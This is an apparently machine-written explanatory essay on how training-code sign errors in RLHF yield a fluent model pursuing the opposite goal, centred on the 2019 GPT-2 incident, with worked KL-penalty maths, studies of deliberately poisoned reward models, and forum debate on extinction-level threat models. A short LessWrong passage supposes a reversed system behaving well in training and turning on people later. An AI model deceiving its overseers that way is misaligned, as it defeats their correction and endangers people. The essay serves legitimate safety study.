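# Which training-code bugs produce a fluent model with an inverted objective, and which produce gibberish

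## How training code tells a model what to aim for

A training bug is a mistake in the program that adjusts a machine-learning model. Developers notice most of them quickly, because the program crashes, the model fails to improve or its output turns to nonsense. A few leave a model that writes as well as before but works towards the wrong goal, occasionally the exact opposite of the intended one, as OpenAI found in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. Whether a mistake can do this depends on how the code represents a goal. The code represents it only as a number attached to each piece of text, and the number's sign determines whether the model will write more text like it or less.

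### The policy, the reference model and the reward model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from an online course on training such models, gives the standard account, in which software cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), the model uses the tokens so far to estimate how likely each possible token is to come next, and repeating this step produces a passage. Pretraining fits the model's parameters, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, to a very large body of text. The model gets its grammar, facts and most of its general ability from this stage. But a pretrained model will continue a cruel letter as readily as a kind one, so developers train it further to favour one kind of text.

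The best-known way to tell a model what to aim for is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with tasks such as continuing a passage of fiction in a positive tone. Later pipelines follow much the same plan. The model being trained is called the policy, and for this purpose it is a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. It starts as a copy of the existing model. A second copy, the reference model, stays frozen so that the code can compare the two throughout training.

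A positive tone is hard to define in code, so another network, the reward model, scores the text. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of the same passage and asked them to pick the best, because they had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. The reward model is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training raises that number for the text people chose relative to the texts they rejected. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for the style tasks.

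Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's released code, describes how the code computes the score. The network reads the prompt and response joined together and produces a number at every token, but the code keeps only the last one. It then rescales the scores so that responses from the reference model have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A response that scores 2 is roughly two standard deviations better than the average response the model wrote before training.

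The policy does not train on this score alone. It trains on a reward, R, with a deduction:

R = r − β · log(policy / reference)

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, "policy" and "reference" are the probabilities the two models give that response, and β (beta) is a positive number that sets how strongly the reward penalizes drifting from the reference model. If the policy has become eight times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.21 points of reward. If the policy has become less likely to write it, the logarithm is negative, and subtracting it adds a little reward. The average of the logarithm over the responses the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another and is never below zero. The whole deduction is therefore called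 the KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. They also rely on it for much of the text's readability, because their labellers judged style and the penalty had to maintain coherence and relevance. They write that without it, a policy optimised for a sentiment score would produce incoherent text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that over-optimised models tend to produce repeated text, sudden changes of language and too many special characters. The goal and fluency therefore depend largely on separate terms of the formula, and each term has its own sign.

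### Where each method gets its signal

Training methods differ in where they get the number that marks a response as good or bad, but they use it in much the same way. In the same book, Lambert writes the common step in reinforcement learning as the change to the parameters that would make a response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. The step makes the response more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The number is usually the advantage, or how much better the response scored than expected.

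Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, usually ones that people wrote or selected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that puts several training methods into one framework, gives every example in supervised fine-tuning a weight of +1, which means that training makes every answer in the file more likely.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Ziegler and colleagues used in their experiments, trains the policy on responses it has just written, using the reward model's scores minus the KL penalty as the reward. Another network, the value function, predicts this reward, and the advantage is calculated from the difference between the actual and predicted reward.

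*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value function. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the paper's experiments). Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it measures how well the response scored relative to the rest of the group.

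Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed file of response pairs, with one response in each pair labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected" (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of the reference model. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or fresh responses during training.

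For mathematics and programming, a verifier can replace the reward model. The verifier is a program, or sometimes another model, that marks an answer right or wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a common setup in which GRPO receives a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the correct one and 0 for any other. If one answer in a group of four is right, the average reward is 0.25, the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Lambert notes that many developers who train this way switch off the KL penalty. This removes the term that protects fluency in RLHF.

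### Why the code is full of minus signs

People describe these goals as things to maximise. The optimiser, the routine that changes the parameters, works the other way round: it takes a number called the loss and makes it smaller. Programmers bridge the gap by putting a minus sign in front of the objective. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of the same course, gives the simplest reinforcement-learning loss as one line of code:

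`loss = -(advantages * seq_log_probs).mean()`

The second variable holds the logarithm of each response's probability, and a comment above the line gives the reason for the minus sign: "negative because we minimize". If someone deletes the minus sign, the program still runs without a warning, but it makes every response that scored above average less likely.

That sign comes late in the pipeline, after several others. The reward model has a loss of its own, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

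−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Ziegler and colleagues print their four-way version of this formula under the name "loss" with no minus sign in front. Minimising it as printed would teach the reward model to favour the texts people turned down. Their reward models worked, so the slip presumably stayed on the page, but it is an apt one for this subject.

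After the reward model scores a response, the code subtracts the KL penalty and subtracts the expected score to get the advantage. Some signs also have to change when code is moved. PPO conventionally applies the KL penalty to the reward, so Lambert's PPO code subtracts beta times the divergence. GRPO puts the same penalty in the loss, so the GRPO code adds it. Both lines are correct, but pasting the PPO line into the GRPO loss would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model. PPO also limits the size of each update by taking the smaller of two quantities, and when both are negated, the code has to take the larger instead.

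### Four outcomes of a bug that does not crash

Suppose a café chain trains a model to write friendly replies to customers' reviews, and the training code has a bug but still runs to the end. Broadly, one of four things can happen.

The model may learn nothing if the scoring function returns the same number for every reply. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so the result is always zero. No reply becomes more or less likely, and the model's replies read as they did before.

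The model may collapse, producing degenerate output such as word salad, endless repetition or empty answers. For example, a typo could set β to zero, which removes the penalty that keeps the policy near ordinary English. The model could then answer every customer with "thank you thank you thank you" until the reply reaches its length limit.

A model has a displaced objective when it writes fluently but pursues a goal that is neither the intended one nor its opposite. For example, if the training script reads the wrong spreadsheet column and gives longer replies higher scores, the model learns to write long replies and answers a complaint about cold coffee with six well-written paragraphs.

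A model with an inverted objective pursues the opposite of the intended goal but still produces well-formed output. For example, if someone swaps the columns for preferred and rejected replies in a dataset that favors politeness, the reward model learns to give rude replies high scores, and the policy trained with it writes grammatical, relevant insults.

Whether a result is an inversion or a displacement depends on what the developers wanted. Curt replies from a café's model are an inversion if the café wanted warmth, but only a displacement if it wanted accuracy.

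### What "coherent" has to mean

Gibberish scores badly on almost every measure, so a falling score alone doesn't distinguish an inverted objective from a collapse. A tester has to compare the trained model with the reference model on fluency, general ability and the score the developers meant to raise. The objective counts as inverted when fluency and general ability stay near the reference model's level but the intended score falls clearly below it. If the intended score doesn't fall but fails to rise, this suggests that the model learnt nothing.

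Research on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated topics, provides usable measures of fluency. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) prints the instructions for its judge, a second language model that rates the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the text is not valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means it shows a clear grasp of the question. The judge is told to ignore correctness, so a completely wrong answer, or something a mean person might say, can still score 100. A test for inversion needs this rule, because a judge that marked down nastiness would rate the café's insulting model as incoherent. However, the instructions also require an answer to be free of hallucinations for full marks, so a model that aims for falsehood could lose points.

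Requiring a minimum coherence score also keeps gibberish from inflating the harm score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge looking for harm does not count gibberish as a refusal to endorse harm, so without that minimum, measured harm rises whenever fluency falls.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add a check on ability. They count an answer as coherent if it scores above 50, and they test each model on three benchmarks (multiple-choice science questions, arithmetic word problems and instruction-following) before and after training. If ability drops by more than five percentage points while misbehaviour rises, they flag the result as possibly confounded. Their results show why both checks are necessary. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points on average while its ability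 rose by one point, so the benchmarks alone would have missed the loss of coherence. Ministral-3-14B showed the largest rise in misbehaviour of the eight models but also lost 6.7 points of ability, and Domingues and colleagues accept that some of the apparent misbehaviour may be lost competence.

The five-point line is a convention, and real cases fall on both sides of it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers with the harmful answer labelled as preferred. On 799 new pairs from eight fields of advice, the model went from never favouring the harmful answer to favouring it 88% of the time, and it lost 5.3 points on a general benchmark for reward models. A model trained the same way on financial advice favoured the harmful answer 98% of the time and lost 4.8 points. Applying the line strictly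 would class the financial model as inverted and the medical one as damaged, which would be odd when their losses differ by only half a point. Both models still outscored an unmodified reward model of similar size on that benchmark, which is better evidence that their ability is intact than which side of the line they fall on.

Ability is hardest to judge when the training goal is itself an ability. If a model trained against a reversed mathematics verifier gets worse at mathematics, that drop is the sign of inversion, so it cannot also serve as proof of general damage. Domingues and colleagues face the same problem with mathematical training data, so they exclude the arithmetic benchmark when comparing training domains and keep the other two benchmarks.

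## The 2019 GPT-2 sign error and the argument it started

Ziegler and colleagues describe the best-known bug to invert a language model's objective in seven sentences near the end of their paper, among the difficulties they ran into. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, the post that announced the work in September 2019, repeats those sentences almost word for word. Later retellings are based on these two accounts, both written by the people who made the mistake.

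### What happened

The bug occurred in the sentiment task, in which GPT-2 read 32 to 64 tokens of a novel and wrote the next 24. Labellers working through the data company Scale AI picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. They were instructed to weigh the moods of the characters and the narrator, but also to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive. A reward model trained on such choices gives explicit passages very low scores, probably lower than it gives passages that are only sad.

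The team refactored the code, reorganising it without meaning to change what it does, and accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy soon produced readable text that was always sexually explicit, however innocent the passage it had to continue. Ziegler and colleagues call the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training run, so they noticed the problem only afterwards.

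A reversed reward pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores lowest. Here, a side rule in the labelling instructions made that offensive text rather than miserable stories, the obvious opposite of happy ones. The rule covered offensive text of every kind, so it doesn't explain why the model produced sexual text rather than, say, racial abuse. The KL penalty may explain it. The team had first fine-tuned the reference model on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels. Love scenes are presumably much more common in novels than tirades of abuse, so the penalty for producing them would have been smaller.

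Ziegler and colleagues suggest that something like Toyota's "Andon cord" could have prevented the outcome. A worker on a Toyota assembly line who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop production, and a similar mechanism would have let any labeller stop the training. The suggestion makes sense only if labellers were seeing the faulty model's output while it trained. They probably were, because the team collected labels during many of its runs, sending fresh samples to Scale and, according to OpenAI, typically waiting about 30 minutes for the answers. If so, the first people to see the explicit text were freelancers who had no way to halt the run.

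Their labels may have made things worse. In this live setup, the team retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in. Each choice against an explicit passage would have trained the reward model to score such text lower, and the reversed sign rewarded the policy for producing low-scoring text. The effect should have faded once all four options were explicit, because a choice among them teaches the reward model little about innocent writing. But the team also sent out mixed sets, with two continuations from the original model and two from the policy, and could add those to the training data. The team also used the mixed sets to measure how often people preferred the trained model to the original. In a live run with this bug, that figure should have fallen towards zero while the team slept.

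### What kept the text readable

A test in the same paper shows how much the KL penalty matters. Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and replaced the human judgements with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, using its score as the reward with the correct sign. The passages to continue included a declaration of love, a quarrel about clothes and a conversation about an exploded aircraft. The model continued all of them with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's average score for this model's output corresponds to 99.97% positive. In a second version, the team added an entropy bonus, a reward for unpredictable output, and the model produced different but equally incoherent text, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

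Without a penalty, a reward with the right sign produced word salad, whereas the wrong-signed reward in the incident produced fluent prose. The runs also differed in that one used a fixed classifier and the other a reward model trained on people's choices. Even so, it is hard to see how the faulty run could have stayed readable unless the penalty was still pulling the policy towards ordinary text. On the sentiment task, the code normally adjusted β to hold the KL divergence near 10. Over 24 tokens, that allows each token the policy writes to be about one and a half times as likely, on average, as it would be under the reference model. At that divergence, the policy can change a passage's subject and tone but has very little room to drift into gibberish.

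Ziegler and colleagues write that the model was "still regularizing towards natural language", which is puzzling. If the bug reversed both the reward model's score and the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the policy would have earned reward for drifting, and the output should have been gibberish.

A video script by Jai and a user called Writer, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a way out. In this reading the faulty code appeared in two places, once in the penalty and once in the total that included the penalty. The first reversal turns the intended reward, r − β · log(policy / reference), into

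r + β · log(policy / reference)

and the second reverses everything:

−r − β · log(policy / reference)

The penalty has changed sign twice and works as intended, while the reward model's score has changed sign once and is upside down.

This is an inference, and Writer presents it as one, noting that OpenAI never released the details. The paper's wording gives it some support. Ziegler and colleagues say that reversing the reward would usually make the text incoherent. That is true only if "the reward" means the total, including the penalty, because an intact penalty would have kept the text readable. Reversing the penalty a second time would then restore fluency. Other details in the script have no such support. It describes a single researcher who made a typo one evening before going home, whereas the paper mentions only a refactor.

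The public evidence can't settle the matter, because the team published neither the faulty change nor any training curves or samples from the run. The code they released handles only a 124-million-parameter model and labels collected in advance, while the main experiments, and presumably the faulty run, used the 774-million-parameter model. It is also uncertain at what stage of the project the bug occurred. The account describes labellers giving explicit text "very low ratings", but in the published method they only picked the best of four samples. An earlier version of the project did ask for scores from 1 to 10, so the bug may date from then, or the phrase may just be loose. The incident is good evidence that a coding error can invert a fluent model's objective, but weak evidence about which error does so.

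### Would anyone notice in time?

In 2020, users of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI, argued about the incident. One user had assumed that an AI could cause something worse than human extinction only through an extremely unlikely run of bad luck. After reading OpenAI's account, this user asked whether an ordinary bug, such as a flipped sign, might be enough to make a system far more capable than GPT-2 promote suffering instead of the human welfare it was built to promote.

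An early answer was that a reversed sign would produce the worst outcome for people only in an otherwise almost perfect AI, because the AI would need an accurate description of what people value. With a poor description and a reversed sign, it would more likely kill everyone for raw materials. The questioner objected that GPT-2 had done exactly what this answer ruled out. The reply was that GPT-2's output was nowhere near the worst possible, and that a future model trained to write programs would write useless code if its reward were reversed. The first point is fair, because "maximally bad" refers only to one reward model's scale. The second depends on how the developers build the reward. A model rewarded only for working code may well lose its skill when the sign changes, but in GPT-2's training a separate term kept the text fluent, and it still worked despite the bug.

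Others expected people to catch the error. One participant wrote that developers would turn such a system off, as OpenAI had, and that it would not learn fast enough to stop them. In fact, by OpenAI's own account, its staff noticed the error only after the run had ended. The incident was harmless because the finished model could only write text.

Another participant disagreed, pointing out that the authors had been asleep and that training can be very quick. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, reached its strength within hours. Someone working on a larger cluster might commit a faulty change, take a short break and come back to a finished system. One reply to the suggestion that careful developers would have automatic checks was that many organisations have both, and that disasters happen when all of them fail at once. Someone else added that computing time is expensive,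 so developers have a financial reason to leave training running overnight.

Participants also estimated the danger numerically. The lowest estimate was "under one in a million", for the chance that a system trained from scratch on the reversed objective would kill everyone before its developers noticed. The participant who gave it thought the system would almost certainly fail to learn anything, as had happened the many times they had made this mistake themselves, and went no lower only because they were uneasy about smaller probabilities. A more worried participant started at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered that by a factor of ten after hearing the argument about switching the system off. The two disagreed by more than their figures suggest, because the first assumed the sign error had already happened, while the second seems to have estimated the whole chain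 of events, including the error, which should give a smaller number.

None of these figures is based on data. The only observation anyone could offer was that the bug had already happened once, at a major AI company. One participant thought future care would reduce the risk by at most a factor of ten. The sceptics did not deny that the bug could recur, and one of them expected it to, but doubted that it would matter much.

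### When the system is already capable

The person who gave the one-in-a-million estimate made an exception for a system that already knew a great deal about the world before its developers added a goal, written as a program, which the system took literally. A sign error in that goal could do real harm. But the same person seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way, and thought that if they did, the difficulty of writing down the right goal at all would be the larger worry.

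GPT-2 fits neither description. Its reward training began after pretraining, so the reversed signal only had to teach it which text to prefer. The experience of people who had reversed a reward and watched their program learn nothing was therefore a poor guide to this case. GPT-2 also acquired its goal through many small parameter updates, rather than being given one to interpret, and someone could have read its output at any point during those updates.

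The questioner also asked whether a reversed system might behave well during training and turn on people later. One commenter replied that a system needs time to learn to deceive, and its developers would notice the fault before then. The commenter conceded that this would change if the system had the capabilities before it had the goal, but thought that design unlikely. Pretraining followed by RLHF does develop much of the capability first, although it does not keep goal and capability in separate modules. The argument is therefore weaker for language models than for the systems the commenter had in mind.

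Another LessWrong user, Dach, argued in *All of Dach's Comments + Replies* that most sign errors would miss the worst outcome. Dach's example was the forum's comment list, which puts the highest-scoring comments first. A bug that reverses the sorting inverts the objective, so the worst comments go to the top. A bug that makes upvotes lower a comment's score, as downvotes already do, replaces the objective with a different one, so comments with no votes go to the top. A third kind of bug might keep a system from ever becoming capable. Many learning programs receive a small bonus for trying new things, and reversing that bonus could make a program avoid anything new.

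The user Anirandis replied that GPT-2 had kept finding new things to write after its sign changed. Dach agreed, but answered that reversing the overall goal leaves a system just as willing to explore, while reversing the exploration bonus does not. This distinction seems right, and it is a better basis for the argument, because a single probability for "a sign error" combines bugs with quite different results. The result depends on which quantity changes sign and what else in the code uses it.

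### Separation from hyperexistential risk

Much of the LessWrong discussion concerned a safeguard proposed before the incident. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone. He argues that designers should keep their systems far from any design that would produce one. An AI that contains an exact description of human values, V, and maximizes V is almost the same program as one that maximizes −V, so a very small fault could turn the best outcome into the worst.

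Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy. The AI's goal becomes

U = V + W

where W makes one meaningless event the worst thing that can happen. His example is a piece of paper bearing a particular long number that nobody would write by chance. If a stray cosmic ray then reversed the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper. Everyone would die, but nobody would be kept alive to suffer.

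He introduces this as an obvious patch but says it would not work. A capable AI would realise that the paper could become a danger only because W names it, and would leave W out of any successor it designed. He then mentions a repair, in which W names an event that means nothing to people but would normally happen at least once, so the AI would have a reason to keep W. Its designers would have to give W a modest weight so that the AI spent only a little effort on preventing the event.

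Anirandis raised a different problem, which no choice of event can fix. A bug might reverse only one part of the goal. If it reverses V and leaves W alone, the AI maximises −V + W. Some invented values show the consequence:

| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | −U | −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone suffers without end | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
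| Everyone dies and the paper fills the universe | −100 | −10,000 | −10,100 | 10,100 | −9,900 |

The AI picks the outcome with the highest number in the column for its goal. With no bug, it picks flourishing. With all of U reversed, it picks the paper, which is the decoy's purpose. With only V reversed, it picks endless suffering and still avoids the paper just as carefully.

The GPT-2 incident fits this third pattern. The score representing human preferences was reversed, while the KL penalty, a separate term in the same sum, still worked as intended. Programmers edit individual terms, and the one well-known case came from an edit, whereas Yudkowsky's cosmic ray example suggests a fault in the final total.

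Anirandis suggested putting the decoy inside the reward model, by training it to score something arbitrary below even torture, so that a single fault would reverse the decoy along with the rest of the reward. GPT-2's labelling instructions had a similar effect by accident. The rule about explicit text had little to do with happiness, but it helped set the bottom of the reward model's scale, and the reversed policy produced explicit text rather than stories of despair. The parallel is loose, because people did want to avoid explicit text. Dach thought it dangerous to give a powerful AI any goal unrelated to human values unless there was no alternative.

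Participants also discussed a construction that they credited to Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. The AI maximises X times U, where U is a score between 0 and 1 and X is some trivial thing that the AI can set to 1 or −1. If the sign of the product changes, the AI sets X to −1 and still aims for the highest U. This protects against a stray minus sign, but not against a reward model that has learned to give bad outcomes scores near 1, as it would if someone had swapped the preferred and rejected answers in its training data.

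For early systems, Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An AI that performs limited tasks and avoids every side effect its operators have not approved does not need a full account of human values. If it has no description of fates worse than death, a reversed sign cannot make it pursue one. When people label examples for it, they can give death and everything worse the same label.

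Two readers commented on the Arbital page that carried the essay, *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. One pointed out that an AI unable to tell death from something worse would have no preference between them if it had to choose, and would refuse a dying patient who begged to die. The other could not see how a system could learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since valuing something means preferring it to something else. This second objection applies to RLHF, because the comparisons that teach its reward model which answers are good also teach it which are bad.

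## Why some sign errors leave the text fluent

The reward in RLHF combines the reward model's score with a KL penalty, and a bug can reverse the sign of either or both. If the penalty's sign is correct, the policy that earns the highest average reward produces fluent text, even when the score's sign is reversed. Reversing the penalty's sign usually makes the highest-reward policy produce gibberish.

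### The best policy when the penalty works

Take a single prompt and suppose that training has found the best policy. Moving a little probability from one response to another must then gain nothing, or the policy could still improve. This holds only if every response earns the same total reward:

r − β · log(policy / reference) = constant

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches an equivalent line with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual device for making probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging it gives

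best policy = reference × exp(r / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the total come to 1. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. *EXACT* (2026) adds that for positive β there is only one best policy, because the objective is strictly concave, like a hill with a single summit.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This interpretation separates training failures where the code defines the wrong target from those where the optimiser misses the right one. A reversed score defines the wrong target, which the optimiser may then reach perfectly.

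Suppose the café chain's model can send only three replies to a review. Reply A is kind, B is cruel and C is word salad. With β at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Reply | Reference probability | r | Best policy, correct signs | Best policy, only r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | 0.50 | +1 | 98.0% | 1.8% |
| B (cruel) | 0.49 | −1 | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| C (word salad) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

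Reversing the sign of r replaces exp(r/β) with exp(−r/β). Cruel replies become more likely than kind ones, while word salad stays as rare as before. The two policies are also about equally far from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.60 for the correct one and 0.61 for the reversed one.

Grammar survives because training changes the relative probability of two responses only if their scores differ. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that when you divide one response's probability by another's, the normalizing constant Z cancels. This leaves the ratio of their reference probabilities times exp(score difference/β). So if a grammatical insult and a garbled one score equally badly, the reversed policy prefers the grammatical one exactly as strongly as the reference model did.

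The reversal is never complete. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that the best policy under a KL penalty still produces some bad outputs if the starting model did. By the same reasoning, the inverted café model would still send a kind reply about once in 55.

### What a reversed penalty rewards

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts. Subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its responses are) and the average log-probability that the reference model gives those responses. The penalty normally rewards variety and text that is likely under the reference model, so reversing its sign pushes the policy toward less varied responses and text that is unlikely under the reference model.

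With this sign the objective is convex in the policy. The KL divergence of a blend of two policies is never more than the average of their separate divergences, so when divergence earns reward, a blend can't beat the better of the two policies in it. Any policy that spreads its probability over several responses is a blend of policies that each give just one. The maximum is therefore a single response, repeated every time, and it is the one with the highest value of

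(r or −r) − β · log(reference)

The first term is r if the score still has the right sign and −r if it doesn't. For the café's three replies, the values are:

| Reply | −β · log(reference) | Total, only the penalty reversed | Total, both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | 0.35 | 1.35 | −0.65 |
| B (cruel) | 0.36 | −0.64 | 1.36 |
| C (word salad) | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Word salad scores highest in both cases. Putting −β into the earlier formula doesn't give these answers, because with a negative β the formula gives the policy with the lowest score instead of the highest. With only the penalty reversed, that lowest-scoring policy is 98% cruel.

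The result of the toy example depends on β. Below about 0.26, the bonus for being unlikely is too small, and the winner is the kind reply or, with both signs reversed, the cruel one. In long texts, even a much smaller β can produce a large bonus, because improbability accumulates token by token. In one of their summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used a β of only 0.03, with summaries of up to 75 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257. At least one of the possible 75-token strings must be no more likely than the average, and a reversed penalty would add at least 24 points to its reward. If the reference model gives each token of an ordinary 75-token summary a one-in-five chance, that summary gets a bonus of about 3.6 points. A difference in quality, usually a point or two on the reward model's scale, could hardly make up the gap.

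### The sign of the penalty in the GPT-2 run

Reversing the signs of both the reward r and the penalty in the GPT-2 run would have made gibberish the best policy. The reported result instead matches Writer's reading, in which the penalty's sign is reversed twice, so only r changes sign.

The two official accounts differ slightly. The paper's remark that the model was still regularising towards natural language describes a mechanism, a penalty that pushed the model towards it. The phrase in OpenAI's post, "while preserving natural language", describes only the result and would fit any explanation of it.

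The way the team set β is another reason to doubt that the penalty was truly reversed. On the sentiment task, a controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the KL divergence was above its target and lowered it when the divergence was below. With the penalty reversed, a higher β pushes the policy further from the original model, which makes the controller raise β again. If the controller acted once per batch, β could double every 35 batches, and a full run of two million continuations had about 1,950 batches. Once the divergence had passed its target, the text would have had little chance of staying readable.

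### What an inverted objective requires

A sign error can produce a fluent model with the opposite goal only if whatever keeps the output well formed survives the bug. This is easiest when fluency is protected by a separate term, as it was in the sentiment task. In one of the summarisation tasks, the instructions asked for a summary that "makes sense on its own", so the score partly reflected coherence. The same bug there would have rewarded summaries that made no sense, and the penalty opposing this had a small coefficient, so gibberish seems more likely. Even the sentiment task had one rule of form in its reward. Any continuation without a full stop in roughly its last third got a fixed reward of −1, and a bug that reversed this too would have given the policy a reward of +1 for not finishing its sentence.

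To invert the objective, the error also has to be consistent across examples. Suppose a bug reverses the score on a random fraction q of the responses. The average reward for a response is then (1 − 2q) · r, where r is the correct reward. At q = 0.25 the average reward is half as large as it should be, so the policy still learns the right goal but more weakly, and the café's model is kind 88% of the time instead of 98%. At q = 0.5 the reversals cancel out and the model learns nothing. The goal inverts only when q is above 0.5. If the reversals aren't random and affect, say, only replies over a certain length, the model learns a different objective, which is to be kind in short replies and cruel in long ones.

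The lowest scores a reward model gives have little effect in normal training, but they affect what the model writes when the reward is reversed. If word salad in the café example scored −3 instead of 0, the kind reply would still get 98% with correct signs. With r reversed, word salad would get 52% and the cruel reply 47%. A sign error therefore causes a partial collapse when the reward model scores nonsense even lower than cruelty, which otherwise seems a sensible ranking. GPT-2's reward model was trained on choices between samples of a language model's prose, which included little gibberish to mark down, while the labelling rule put explicit text near the bottom of the scale. A grader that marks answers only right or wrong gives nonsense and a plausible mistake the same score, so when it is reversed, only the reference model's probabilities favour the plausible mistake.

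In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open-source reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The tokens included fragments of code, stray whitespace and parts of words. In a two-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma, "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.6, while the lowest scores, around −9.5, went largely to slurs and to words such as "Hitler" and "murderers". Reversing that model's score would reward hateful words above random fragments. But the ten models differed widely, and they were less sensitive to differences among low-scoring tokens than among high-scoring ones. An inverted policy might therefore get a vaguer target than the intended policy did. The test also covered only single tokens, so it doesn't show how a reward model would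 score a whole paragraph of nonsense.

Finally, the policy has to be able to reach the opposite goal from where it starts. If a fraction p of the reference model's responses already show some behaviour, a policy that always shows it, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of log(1/p), so the penalty is larger for rarer behaviours. GPT-2's KL target on the sentiment task was 10, which is enough for the policy to always write a kind of text that the reference model writes once in 22,000 tries. Explicit continuations were surely more common than that in a model trained on novels, even after an innocent passage. Negative film reviews are easier still to reach from a model that has learned from real reviews, good and bad. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI describes how to train such a version of GPT-2 to write only negative reviews, and Hugging Face's *GPT2-IMDB-neg (LM + RL)*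 was trained from another for the same purpose on only 25,600 samples. The policy can't learn a behaviour that the reference model never produces, however low that behaviour's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that even when β shrinks towards zero, the policy settles on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model supports.

### Where training departs from the optimum

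This analysis describes the best policy, but training may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall when the Amazon review classifier supplied the reward. They estimated the best policy's expected reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the trained policy was still significantly below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. PPO and GRPO also optimise substitutes that only approximate this objective, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). These limits matter little when the score is reversed, because a policy partway to the inverted optimum is still fluent and still moving in the wrong direction.

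They matter more for a reversed penalty. The convexity argument identifies the highest peak, but with this sign every policy that always gives the same response is a peak, and training climbs from wherever it starts. It starts at the reference model, where log(policy / reference) is zero for every response and a reversed penalty has no effect. The score moves the policy first, and the penalty then pushes it further in the same direction. In an idealised version of training, where the log-probabilities of any two responses move apart at a rate equal to the gap in their total rewards, the café model with both signs reversed would pass through the policy that is 98% cruel and end at 100% cruel. Word salad has the highest total, but its probability starts at 1% and never catches up.

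A run with both signs reversed could have produced fluent explicit text for a while, so the literal reading of the GPT-2 account isn't impossible. But the team looked at the model after training had finished, when a reversed penalty would have been rewarding drift for the full run. Real training also uses random samples, so a reversed penalty would amplify accidental drift as well as the intended kind. The reading in which the penalty's two reversals cancel fits better.

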